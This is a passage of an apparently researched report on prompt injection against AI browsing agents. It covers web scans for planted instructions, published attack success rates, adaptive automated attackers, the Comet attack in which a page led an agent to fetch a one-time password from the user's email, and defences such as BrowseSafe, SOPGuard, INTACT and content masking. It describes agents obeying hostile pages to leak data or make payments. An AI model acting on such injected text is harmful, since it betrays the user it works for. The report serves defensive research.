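| Google | Common Crawl | Counts not given | None |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Common Crawl and two search services | 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts | In 81 of 5,200 tests, a model asked to summarize a page followed the instruction |
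| Sewani | Forcepoint's monitoring data | Ten pages | None |
| Zscaler | Not stated | Eleven sites | Four of 26 models made the payment in a simulation |
| Andrews | Common Crawl | 30 sites | Test agents came across planted text during everyday tasks |

Zscaler tested an agent it had built itself, with simulated money and no spending limit, but described the results as "measurable real-world impact". The scammer's cryptocurrency account had received real payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site requested, so they probably came from something else. In the DeBank case, two of the 26 models accepted the fake site, each in a different test, and no model did so when the genuine site was among the pages it saw.

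Forcepoint found the text on the pages, which doesn't show that any agent acted on it. Sewani therefore goes further than the evidence by concluding that in every case an agent reads the page and a real action follows. AI News (2026) also overstated the evidence when it reported that public web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents. It attributed the warning to Google's researchers, but Google's post does not describe any hijacked agents.

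A rough calculation suggests that few prompt injections on the web would cause harm. Suppose agents opened a billion pages chosen at random from Common Crawl. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, about 8,000 of those pages would contain a prompt injection. In their full collection, at most 1.3% of the affected pages contained a damaging command or a request for secrets, which would leave at most about 100 of the 8,000. Models followed 1.6% of the instructions in the team's tests, so one or two of those 100 might work, and only if the agent had the necessary access.

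The estimate is probably too low because agents do not choose pages at random. An attacker who can draw agents to a page, as Zscaler's scammer tried to do through search results, needs very few pages. Khodayari and colleagues' list of purposes also has no category for unauthorized payments, which several of the security companies' cases involved.

Some site owners may already have better evidence. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 instances, on 18 hosts, of text that serves as a trap by asking an AI visitor to contact another address or otherwise reveal itself. The owners of these traps could count from their own records how often AI systems read the text and obeyed it, though the counts would include programs that collect text in bulk as well as agents working for a user.

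### Comparison with the crawls of 2007

The Google team of 2007 counted a page as malicious only after opening it in a browser and seeing the computer change. The recent scans mostly stop one step earlier, after software has found a suspicious page and a person has confirmed what the text appears to ask for. To match the older method, researchers would have a standard agent carry out ordinary tasks on each page, using simulated accounts, and record whether it did anything its user hadn't asked for. The model tests by Khodayari and colleagues come closest, but they covered 100 instructions and one task, summarizing, in which the model could not take actions.

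Prompt injection is also far rarer than drive-by downloads were. Google's crawl found 3.4 million malicious addresses on more than 180,000 sites in ten months of 2007, while Khodayari and colleagues found prompt injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts in one archive. The periods and methods differ, but those differences can't easily explain a gap of more than three-hundredfold. Most of the pages with prompt injections also pose little danger to an agent's user.

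The recent pages seem to be less popular as well. Khodayari and colleagues found the lowest rates of such instructions among the 10,000 most visited sites and the highest among sites ranked below 100,000, although job boards, shops and web hosts had elevated rates even among the top-ranked sites. Malvertising, by contrast, tended to reach people on popular sites.

The 2007 crawls suggested that outsiders would supply most hostile instructions, but site owners wrote most of the text that scans have found so far. This comparison is inconclusive because the study does not report who supplied the malicious instances, and a sentence that a hacker added to a page could be mistaken for the owner's. User comments on 81 hosts do fit the 2007 pattern. None of the scans counts advertisements or outside scripts separately.

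Attackers in 2007 usually wanted money, whereas most people who now write instructions for AI agents into web pages want to amuse themselves, promote something or stop AI systems from using their work. Site owners who object to AI systems using their work had no counterpart among the attackers of 2007, and their motive will probably last for as long as AI companies collect text from sites that object. Their instructions can still interfere with an agent reading the page for an ordinary visitor.

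It is harder to judge whether the people planting these instructions are organized. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues collected. Sewani takes shared templates as a sign of organized tooling, but people can also copy a well-known joke or a published example independently. One template appeared on 1,463 pages that belonged to only two hosts, so some of the repetition comes from a single owner using the same sentence throughout a site. Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Investigators in 2007 could connect attacks through shared servers, but Zscaler could link its ten sites only because their operator had used one GitHub account.

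### Whether attackers are still at an early stage

Google described the attacks in its scan as unsophisticated and expected them to become more common and more sophisticated. Later evidence mostly supports its description. Pranks were still the majority in Andrews's scan of data from September 2026, seven months after the last archive Google examined, although Andrews's scan covered only one part of what a server sends.

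However, these methods find crude attacks much more reliably than skilled ones. All three searches of Common Crawl looked for known phrases or labels in an archive that anyone can inspect, and a careful attacker would avoid that wording and keep their pages out of the archive. The scans are therefore good evidence that many amateurs are experimenting, but they could easily have missed professionals. The ad-review case and Zscaler's linked sites suggest that at least a few scammers are doing more than playing jokes.

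There are also signs of a market for prompt-injection tools. *Notes from Underground*, by Proofpoint, another company that sells security products, describes criminals advertising the tools on closed forums and discussing their use in malvertising. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports prices starting at about $150 a month. The products include generators for emails, documents, calendar invitations and web pages. It is uncertain how reliably they work, and Yaniv Miron, a researcher at Proofpoint, said most reporting on prompt injection so far had come from research and speculation rather than observed attacks.

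An advertisement on a forum shows that somebody hopes to sell a tool, not that prompt injection supports a trade like the one in exploit kits. Such a trade would have sellers who quoted success rates against particular agents and updated their products as developers improved those agents. Others would specialize in supplying visits from agents, as traffic sellers once supplied visits from vulnerable browsers. Investigators would also find unrelated hacked sites or advertisements serving the same customer, and banks would see disputed payments that agents had made.

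Such a trade would not need many successes. A scammer selling a $3 licence needs 50 payments a month to cover a $150 subscription. If agents paid as often as the models did in Zscaler's simulation, that would take 325 visits. But those visits would have to come from agents that could spend money without asking their users, and nobody knows how many of those exist. Whether the trade develops may therefore depend more on the number of such agents than on the number of pages with instructions.

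### What the scans miss

The 2007 crawls missed attacks that servers showed only to chosen visitors, and the same cloaking can hide prompt injections. Andrews found 139 sites whose responses recorded whether the server had classified its visitor as an AI bot, and 136 had classified Common Crawl's program as one, so servers can already tell some automated visitors from people. Being classified this way might help researchers a little, because a site that shows special text to every AI bot would show it to Common Crawl too. It doesn't help them find text that an attacker shows only to one particular agentic browser. None of the six studies compares what an agent and a crawler receive from the same addresses across the web.

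The scans also miss most advertisements. Scripts usually load ads afresh for each visit, but Common Crawl stores only what the server sent and does not run scripts, so it misses ads and anything else that scripts add. The scans therefore cannot test whether advertising delivers a disproportionate share of the instructions that agents read.

Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login and sites that forbid crawling, which excludes most social media. Google says prompt injections have appeared on social media and plans a separate study. Private messages, inboxes and account pages are harder for outsiders to examine, but an agent that works in its user's accounts reads them routinely. A stranger can get text to such an agent by sending an email and doesn't need a website.

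A snapshot of the web also overrepresents long-lived instructions. If equal numbers of one-year and three-day instructions appeared every month, a snapshot would contain about 120 times as many of the one-year kind. This bias makes prompt injections look longer-lived in Khodayari and colleagues' results. Of the affected pages for which they found an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% had contained a prompt injection then too. A short advertising campaign could easily start and end between two archived copies of a page.

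Khodayari and colleagues searched only text, mostly for English phrases, so they would have missed instructions in pictures and in many other languages. Agents that work from screenshots could read both.

Companies that run browsing agents are better placed to measure exposure, because their systems handle each page as the agent receives it, including advertisements and the user's inbox. They could publish the number of suspected prompt injections per million pages read, and how many of those the agent followed. They would have to do this without revealing users' private pages, and their detectors would still miss some attacks.

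## Tests of browsing agents: how often hostile pages succeed, and how far training and filtering help

A hostile instruction has no effect unless an agent reads and obeys it. Developers and outside testers attack agents to measure how often this happens, and some publish the results. The lowest published success rates for these attacks are now close to zero, but they come from one company, and what they mean for a user depends heavily on which attacks the testers chose.

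### How a test works

To test a browsing agent, a tester needs a task, a hostile page and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. Suppose the task is to find a shop's returns policy, and the agent can see the user's home address. The tester builds a fake shop page that contains the policy and an instruction to send the address to an outsider. When the agent finishes, a program checks whether the address was sent there. The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

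The tester still makes many choices that affect the rate. An agent that starts to obey and then stops may count as a success for the attacker or as a failure. The tester can report the share of all attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did, which is usually higher. The agent may run with all the finished product's safeguards or with none. The attacks may come from a collection that developers have already seen or from experts who revise each one until it works. A good test also records how often the agent completes its tasks, because no attack would succeed against an agent that refused every task.

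Rates from different tests therefore can't be compared directly, even when the tests share a name. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark built from attacks that people submitted to public competitions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gave a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5 on the same benchmark. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.) The rates differ because the September test included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the testers now let some requests pass to an older model, as Anthropic's products do.

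### Rates for current products

The September system card also has the most detailed results for browsing. Anthropic built 110 simulated browsing environments and kept them out of the model's training. Testers developed attacks by trying them on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran those attacks against newer models, with ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always encounters the attack, so the success rates don't account for how often a real agent would encounter one.

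| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without safeguards | Successful attempts with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Auto mode is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. One part checks content before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. The other part checks each action the model proposes and blocks dangerous ones. Claude Cowork, the product in this test, always runs the first part, so the rates without safeguards are for a configuration that no Cowork user gets.

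Despite the zeros, attacks could sometimes work. If all *n* independent trials fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Counting all 1,100 attempts gives an upper limit of 0.27%. But the ten attempts at each scenario have a lot in common, and counting the 110 scenarios instead gives a limit of 2.7%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Alongside these results, Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode blocked something the user wanted.

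Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 reached a different model. When a request appears to involve hacking or biology, a separate safety filter hands the session to an older model. This happened in 16% of attempts, which account for 21 of the 29 successes. Opus 4.8 handled about 120 attempts and obeyed the attacker in 20 of them, or one in six. Fable 5.1 itself handled about 920 and obeyed in eight, or less than 1%. The two groups of attempts may have differed in other ways, since something in the Opus 4.8 group triggered the filter. The attacks may also have suited Opus 4.8 better, because testers had developed them against the version before it. Still, a person using Fable 5.1 gets this mixture of models, so the filter can make a hostile page more likely to succeed.

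Anthropic has since released several models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 has improved. Anthropic's strongest public model is now Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

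Older results suggest how far the rates have fallen. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported an attack success rate of 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. Those attacks came from an automated attacker that could adapt over 100 attempts per environment, so the change from 1.4% to zero doesn't measure progress. Tests of computer use, in which the agent operates a whole desktop, allow a closer comparison. In February 2026, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, or 57.1% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. In September, a test with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts at each found successes against Fable 5.1 in only two, although the scenarios and the attacker may have changed.

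Other developers publish much less. When VentureBeat compared their safety documents in June 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had one prompt injection score, which covered known attacks through connectors, the links between a model and services such as email. Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Neither company's documents reported how often hostile web pages succeed.

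The Gray Swan benchmark compares models from different companies. It covers coding, computer use and other tools, but has no separate browsing category. It measures how often an attacker finds at least one successful attack within a set number of attempts. For Fable 5.1, the overall rate was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Its rate in computer use, the category most like browsing, was 4.1% with fifteen attempts. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, had an overall rate of 9.2% with fifteen attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

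Gray Swan ran these tests, but Anthropic published them in a document about its own product. The Claude models ran without their special defences against prompt injection, and Anthropic does not know which safeguards the other companies' models had. Still, the gap is so large that differences in testing probably don't explain all of it.

### Attacks through someone else's part of the page

Given the history of malvertising, it matters whether an agent resists advertisements as well as it resists hostile sites, but Anthropic's browser results do not separate the two. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) considers two kinds of attacker. One controls the whole site, as its owner or after breaking into it. The other is an ordinary user who posts on an honest site, such as a seller writing a product description. The paper also describes WASP, an earlier benchmark that puts hostile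 instructions into other users' posts on otherwise honest sites.

Advertisers control less of a page than its owner does, but unlike commenters they can pay to appear on thousands of sites at once. Parker's post about Chrome's agent lists advertisements and social media posts among the attack routes that Google's automated tests prioritize, because they can reach so many people. The post gives no success rates.

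A tester could measure the risk from ads by putting the same instruction in an article, a comment and a framed advertisement, then comparing the success rates. The results would depend on the harness as well as the model. If the harness never passes the frame's text to the model, the attack from the ad will fail with any model. If the harness merges that text with the article's, the attack from the ad may succeed as often as the one from the article. A single success rate for the whole agent would not show this difference, even though a developer could fix the merging without retraining the model.

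### Comet and the search for a filter

*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a prompt injection attack that the security team at Brave, a browser maker, demonstrated on Perplexity's Comet in 2025. The user asked Comet only to summarize a page, but the agent then acted on other sites where the user had accounts, for example by fetching a one-time password from the user's email or opening a banking portal. The attack worked even though neither the email service nor the bank had a flaw.

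Perplexity could not patch this weakness as it could an ordinary bug. Citing later analyses of AI browsers, Vardanyan writes that prompt injection still worked after several rounds of fixes. Vardanyan runs a company that makes browser agents and argues for a more specialized kind, so the company could benefit if general ones are seen as weak.

In November 2025 Perplexity released BrowseSafe, a classifier that inspects pages before a browsing agent acts on them. It is the nearest counterpart to Safe Browsing, but it judges a page's content instead of looking up its address, so it can catch an attack on a page that nobody has reported. It also examines the copy of the page that the agent received, which means an attacker can't evade it by showing harmless content to crawlers.

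Zhang and colleagues designed BrowseSafe to work as follows:

1. The developer marks every tool that might return content from outsiders, including tools that read web pages, emails and calendar invitations.
2. When the agent uses one of these tools, the classifier checks the original content. It doesn't rely on the agent's summary, which the attack may already have influenced.
3. The classifier divides a long page into pieces and checks them at the same time, while the agent's model plans its next step. If any piece looks hostile, the system blocks the whole page.
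4. The agent receives a notice in place of the page, so that it can tell the user and try something else. The notice leaves out the suspicious text, in case the agent obeys it while trying to explain it.

The team built 14,719 pages using content that a browser agent with millions of users had fetched from real sites, after removing personal details. They planted attacks in about half the pages and added to both halves harmless elements that resembled attacks. They trained BrowseSafe on three-quarters of the pages and compared it with other detectors on the rest.

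| Detector | Share of attacks caught | Share of alarms that were correct | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, a small classifier | 22.1% | 98.3% | 0.2 seconds |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 79.2% | 93.0% | About 2 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longest reasoning | 80.1% | 93.5% | 23 to 36 seconds |
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | 97.8% | Under 1 second |

BrowseSafe had an advantage because it had trained on similar pages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would have done as well or better with the same training. A detector can also catch more attacks by raising more false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught up to 87% of the attacks, but it flagged more than a quarter of the harmless pages, which would make an agent almost unusable.

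Zhang and colleagues aimed for BrowseSafe to flag 1% of harmless pages, but its scores on the test set imply that it flagged nearly 2%. Even at 1%, an agent that reads 50 harmless pages during a task has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of being interrupted at least once, if false alarms are independent.

Outside the test, most alarms would also be false, because hostile pages are rare. In the live-web scan by Khodayari and colleagues, about eight pages in a million contained an injected instruction. In a million such pages, a detector with BrowseSafe's catch rate would find about seven of the eight and raise 10,000 false alarms. That is roughly 1,500 false alarms for each correct one, whereas the test had one false alarm for every 44 correct ones. People kept paying attention to Safe Browsing's warnings partly because they were rare and usually right. Users who saw this many false alarms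 would soon learn to ignore them, so a developer would have to let the agent handle most alarms without asking the user.

BrowseSafe also did worse on unfamiliar attacks. Its score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.91 out of 1 in the standard test, 0.86 for kinds of attack missing from training and 0.79 for attacks in unfamiliar parts of a page. The score did not fall on unfamiliar websites. BrowseSafe reads only text, so it does not cover attacks in images. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending borderline pages to a slower and more capable model.

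In Anthropic's November 2025 test, better filtering helped more than a better model. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5. The company's improved safeguards reduced those rates to 1.9% and 1.4%. The quality of the safeguards mattered, since the previous ones reduced the rate against Opus 4.5 only to 7.6%.

### Retraining as a kind of update

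Automatic updates protected browsers by delivering fixes before attackers could make much use of a flaw. Developers can update agents' models even faster, because the models usually run on the developers' own servers and can be replaced for everyone at once, without waiting for users to restart anything.

But a software patch removes a particular flaw, whereas retraining only makes a model less likely to obey certain kinds of text. OpenAI's 2025 post about hardening Atlas describes how the company trained a second language model to attack the agent, rewarding it when an attack worked. The attacking model writes an injection, tries it in a simulation and revises it based on the agent's response. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that succeeded and looks for weaknesses in its other safeguards. The attacking model can then start again on the retrained agent.

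It is hard to tell how much retraining lowered the rates. Without safeguards, the attack success rate in Anthropic's browser test fell from 6.04% for Fable 5 to 2.64% for Fable 5.1, but Anthropic's other filters also changed between the two versions. In the Gray Swan benchmark, those filters sent 60% of Fable 5's requests to older models, but only 23% of Fable 5.1's. If the same happened in the browser test, some of the improvement may have come from sending fewer requests to older models.

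Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks generally do worse once attackers adapt to them. In Anthropic's coding tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The success rate rose from 2.7% to 90.9% against Opus 5 and from 0.3% to 19.5% against Sonnet 5. The models hadn't changed, so a low rate may show only that the attacker was weak.

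Anthropic regards the stronger version of Shade as a stress test. That version trained on the same scenarios in which it was later tested, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt. Those are reasonable objections to treating 90.9% as a forecast. But real attackers may also prepare, since anyone can buy access to a popular browsing agent and practise on it before attacking other users.

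The stronger Shade also succeeded in 56.9% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. The filters had sent 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and all of the successes came through that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and did not obey the attacker in any of them. Browser makers had to persuade users to give up old versions, but here the developer's own system kept an old version in use.

### One success in a hundred pages

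Vardanyan argues that even a 1% attack success rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to someone's bank, email and workplace. A low rate can still produce a high risk if the agent meets many hostile pages. If each page independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 pages succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Repeated tests suggest that outcomes are not independent, and that an agent tends to fall for certain attacks repeatedly and resist others every time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in Gray Swan's tests of Opus 4.5. If every attempt had been independent, an attacker would have succeeded at least once in 38% of cases after ten attempts and in more than 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Anthropic's browser test of Fable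 5.1 shows the same pattern. If its 29 successful attacks had been spread randomly across the 110 scenarios, they would have affected about 26 of them, but they affected only ten.

The same is probably true on the web, where a small number of templates account for most known injections. In the extreme case, all 100 pages contain the same attack and the agent always responds to it in the same way. The chance of at least one success is then only 1%, but an agent that obeys the first page will also obey the other 99.

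Dependence of this kind changes how many users suffer an attack, but not the average number of successful attacks. If a million users' agents each met 100 hostile pages, a 1% success rate would produce about a million successful attacks. If outcomes were independent, those attacks would affect about 634,000 users. With the most extreme dependence, they would affect 10,000 users, 100 times each. The extreme case is better for most users, and it is easier for the developer to deal with because one fix would stop all the attacks.

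An attacker may also learn from each failure, in which case the attempts are not independent. Later pages are then more likely to succeed than earlier ones, and the chance of at least one success can exceed 63%.

Most individual users today would meet far fewer than 100 hostile pages. At the rate in the live-web scan, an agent would have to open about 12.5 million randomly chosen pages to find that many, although attackers can raise that rate by drawing agents to their pages. But if a developer has millions of users, their agents could easily meet 100 hostile pages between them in a day. The 63% figure is therefore more useful for estimating the chance that an attack succeeds against at least one of a developer's agents than for predicting the risk to one user.

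### Reducing the harm of each success

Developers don't claim that training will permanently reduce the success rate to zero. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, and a month earlier Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem". They argue that several layers of defence make successes rarer and that limits on what the agent may do make each success less harmful. The expected harm is the number of hostile pages an agent reads, multiplied by the success rate and by the average damage from a success, so reducing any of the three helps.

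Layering defenses reduces the success rate of attacks. If a filter misses 15.9% of attacks, as BrowseSafe did, and 2.64% of those work on the model, about 0.4% of all attacks succeed. This assumes that attacks that get past the filter are no more likely than others to work on the model. Anthropic's two main layers check different things, incoming content and outgoing actions, which makes it less likely that one attack will get past both.

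A persistent attacker can still get past a layer that stops most attempts. In the coding test with the stronger Shade, Anthropic's content filter cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%. But Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filter. The filter mainly delayed an attacker who could keep trying and needed only one success. It would help more against someone who gets a single chance with each agent, such as a scammer waiting for visitors to a web page. It also gives the developer more failed attempts from which to detect the attack.

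Limiting what an agent is allowed to do reduces the damage from successful attacks, even if the model gets no better at recognizing them. Suppose an agent can spend up to $5,000 on a saved card and obeys one hostile page in 100. The expected loss could be as high as $50 for each hostile page it reads. With a total spending limit of $50, it would be at most 50 cents. Anthropic checked the successful attacks in its browser test by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. That result depends on what the scenarios allowed the agent to do, and a user may give an agent more access.

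Vardanyan wants ordinary code to enforce the limits, because a model that decides what is safe can itself fall for an attack. Vardanyan would also replace general assistants with specialized agents that can access only what one kind of task requires, but this would give up much of what makes a general agent useful. Code can easily enforce a spending limit by comparing two numbers. It is much harder to write a rule for an agent that has to read private messages and send replies, because a program cannot easily tell whether a reply contains something the user would want to keep private.

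## Isolation and permission systems for agents: designs and test results

A program can record which site each piece of text came from and check that record before the agent sends anything, even if it can't determine what is private. Some research teams have built systems based on this idea, while others restrict what the agent reads or which requests it can make. All of these systems put ordinary code between the model and the browser, so a limit can hold even after a page has misled the model. They differ in which attacks they cover and how much work they leave to users and website owners.

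### How an agent carries data between sites

Site isolation doesn't stop an agent from reading an account number on a bank's page and later typing it into a forum, because no script crosses the boundary between the two sites.

In June 2026, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* introduced SOPBench, a test suite that measures how often agents leak data in this way. It imitates ten kinds of site that hold private data, such as banks, email services and pharmacies, and five places where a leak could do harm (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), which makes 50 pairs of source and destination. In each run, the agent completed an ordinary task on the private site and then started another on the destination site, where an injected instruction asked for the private data. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so the results exclude partial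 leaks.

Results varied widely across the five agent systems tested, and even within one system. BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model, leaked data from a human-resources site to the imitation of Reddit in 3% of runs with hand-written injections. When the destination was a form that the attacker owned, it leaked in every run for nine of the ten kinds of private site. The low rates also depended on a weak attacker. The 3% rate rose to 49% after another model repeatedly revised the injections.

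The researchers had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they made only three runs for each pair. Three runs provide little evidence about any one pair, so the totals are more useful. Atlas leaked in 99 of its 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 92 of 150.

In one test with no attacker, the researchers placed a private page in a frame on another site's page, then asked BrowserOS to summarize the whole page and write the summary into a text box there. BrowserOS copied private data into the box in every run with all three models. It never leaked private data when it visited the two pages one after the other, again with no injected instructions. Accidental leaks may therefore happen mostly on pages that combine content from several sites.

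*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a January 2026 review by the security company Trail of Bits, reports the same weakness in real products. It doesn't name them because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. In one attack, a hostile page made the agent collect data from a service where the user was logged in and send it to the attacker. In another, the agent logged the user into the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed.

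The review also found that many agentic browsers used versions of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, that were weeks or months behind on security patches. A hostile page could therefore combine prompt injection with an exploit for a known browser flaw to carry out a traditional drive-by download.

### Labelling data by its source

SOPGuard, from the same team as SOPBench, extends the same-origin policy to the agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest well-reviewed kettle at an online shop for no more than $50, and to send it to a friend whose address is in the user's contacts on a mail site. SOPGuard handles the purchase as follows:

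1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label for the page's origin. The friend's address gets the mail site's label, and the prices and reviews get the shop's.
2. When the agent produces new text, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it drew on and gives the new text all of their labels. A delivery note containing the address and the name of the kettle would carry both sites' labels.
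3. Before the agent types anything into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels on the text with the page's own origin. The address has the mail site's label and the form belongs to the shop, so SOPGuard stops the agent from typing it.
4. A pop-up names the two origins and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer. The user wants the kettle delivered, so the user approves.

The second step is the hardest. A simpler system could label everything the agent writes with every site it has visited, but then the user would have to approve each word the agent typed at the shop after it had opened the contacts. SOPGuard instead relies on the model to choose which labels apply. The researchers scored the model's labels against those of human annotators by dividing the number of labels both used by the number either used. With GPT-5.4, the average score was at least 0.955 for data from two to ten origins.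 A smaller model scored lower.

Relying on the model also gives attackers a new target, because a hostile page can try to mislead the model about where text came from. When the researchers attacked the labelling directly, the leak rate rose slightly, and the automated attacks needed many more attempts.

On the standard SOPBench tests, SOPGuard reduced BrowserOS's violation rate to 0.00, including in the test with the embedded frame. The agent completed about as many tasks as before and took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. Filtering did much worse. None of the five injected-text detectors the researchers tried had low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms on the destination pages.

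The result of zero violations excludes transfers that the user approves. SOPGuard caught the transfers in the test, but this doesn't show whether users would refuse the harmful ones.

SOPGuard also doesn't protect against attacks on the shop's own page. A hostile review there could persuade the agent to choose an overpriced kettle. SOPGuard would let the agent click the purchase button without a warning, because all the text comes from the shop's site and SOPGuard checks what the agent types.

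### Planning one element at a time

Labels based on origin are also only as accurate as the browser's attribution, which counts most third-party elements as the site's own. INTACT, which Iqbal published in October 2026, instead records which script created or changed each element. It also changes how the model reads the page.

A conventional agent gives the model the whole page at once, so a sentence in an advertisement can influence what the agent does with the checkout button. INTACT shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a short log of the actions it has chosen so far, and asks whether the task requires any action on that element. An advertisement can still mislead the model about the advertisement itself, but it can't influence the decision about the checkout button, which the model makes in a separate call without seeing the advertisement's text.

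The harness then carries out an action only if the element supports it, so the agent can't click a heading that isn't part of a link or button, whatever text the heading contains. The harness also asks the user before the agent acts on any third-party element.

Iqbal tested this on copies of 1,091 real pages, each with an attack added. Iqbal told the model to obey any instructions it found, so that the test would measure the design and not the model's resistance. A conventional planner followed 73.1% of the attacks. INTACT's planner let through 12.8%, or 140 attacks, and each could at most lead to a request for the user's consent. In nearly all of the 140, the attacker invited the agent to act on the attacker's own element. In 546 of the tests, the attacker wanted the agent to copy data from elsewhere on the page. The conventional planner did so in 345 of these, and INTACT's planner in none.

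In one of Iqbal's case studies, a shop's checkout page embeds a payment provider's card form in a frame. The same-origin policy prevents the provider from seeing what is in the cart. In the attack, the provider's form asks the agent for the item names. The conventional planner supplied them along with the card details. INTACT's planner supplied only the card details, and the harness waited for the user's consent before sending them because the form belonged to a third party.

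INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner, because it made 55 calls to the model instead of one. The price roughly doubled but remained under half a cent. Iqbal estimates that making many of the calls in parallel would reduce the time to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version.

The effect on usefulness is less certain. Iqbal had a model judge both planners' work, and on 3.7% of tasks it found only the conventional plan adequate. The true figure could easily be higher, because the judge was the same model that had written the plans, it couldn't reach a verdict on about a third of them, and nobody carried them out. INTACT's plan included every step of the conventional one on only 66% of tasks, although many of the missing steps were unimportant, such as answering a cookie notice. INTACT's planner also can't compare values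 in different elements, so it would struggle with a task such as finding the cheapest kettle.

### Hiding strangers' text from the agent

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes untrusted text before the agent sees the page. The site's owner marks the parts they can't vouch for, such as reviews, comments and advertisements, and the agent sees a placeholder instead of each one.

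To find a well-reviewed kettle, the agent still needs to know what the reviews contain. It can ask a second model about a placeholder. The second model reads the text behind the placeholder but can't act in the browser, and it must answer with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list the agent supplied. A hostile review could make the second model report five stars, but it couldn't pass the agent a sentence telling it to visit another site.

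To test this, the team strengthened prompt injection attacks with 12 different goals on GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent, 8% of the time against one whose instructions warned about injections, and never against one that used masking. When the team unmasked just the element that contained the attack, the success rate rose to 6%. With so few attacks, the difference between 6% and 8% means little, so mislabelling that one element could remove most of masking's advantage over a simple warning.

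The team labelled three real sites by hand, which took 15 to 30 rules per site. A model can also predict the labels from a page's structure, without seeing any text that might mislead it. It missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab.

Masking increased the cost of a task by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84 on ten websites that the team built, and the agents completed as many tasks as they did without masking. Some tasks on GitLab needed free text from a hidden element, such as a contributor's name, and the agent could receive it only after the user approved the wording.

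Masking stops strangers from giving the agent instructions, but they can still give it false answers. In the kettle example, false answers could lead the agent to the wrong kettle. Nikolić and colleagues found that they could lead an agent to invite someone to the wrong project, or to add the wrong person to the right one.

Zverev and colleagues' system, SPIDES, also hides strangers' text, but it tracks what happens if the agent reads any. Each element has two labels. One records whether the site's operator vouches for the content, and the other lists who may read it. Text that combines several sources may go only to readers that all the sources permit. If the contacts allow {user, mail site} and the shop's order history allows {user, shop}, text that draws on both allows only {user}.

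SPIDES initially hides strangers' text and private data from the agent, which can move a hidden value from one place to another without seeing it. The agent can also ask to see the value, but SPIDES then applies stricter rules for the rest of the task. Once the agent has read a stranger's text, any click that might use the user's account on a trusted site requires approval.

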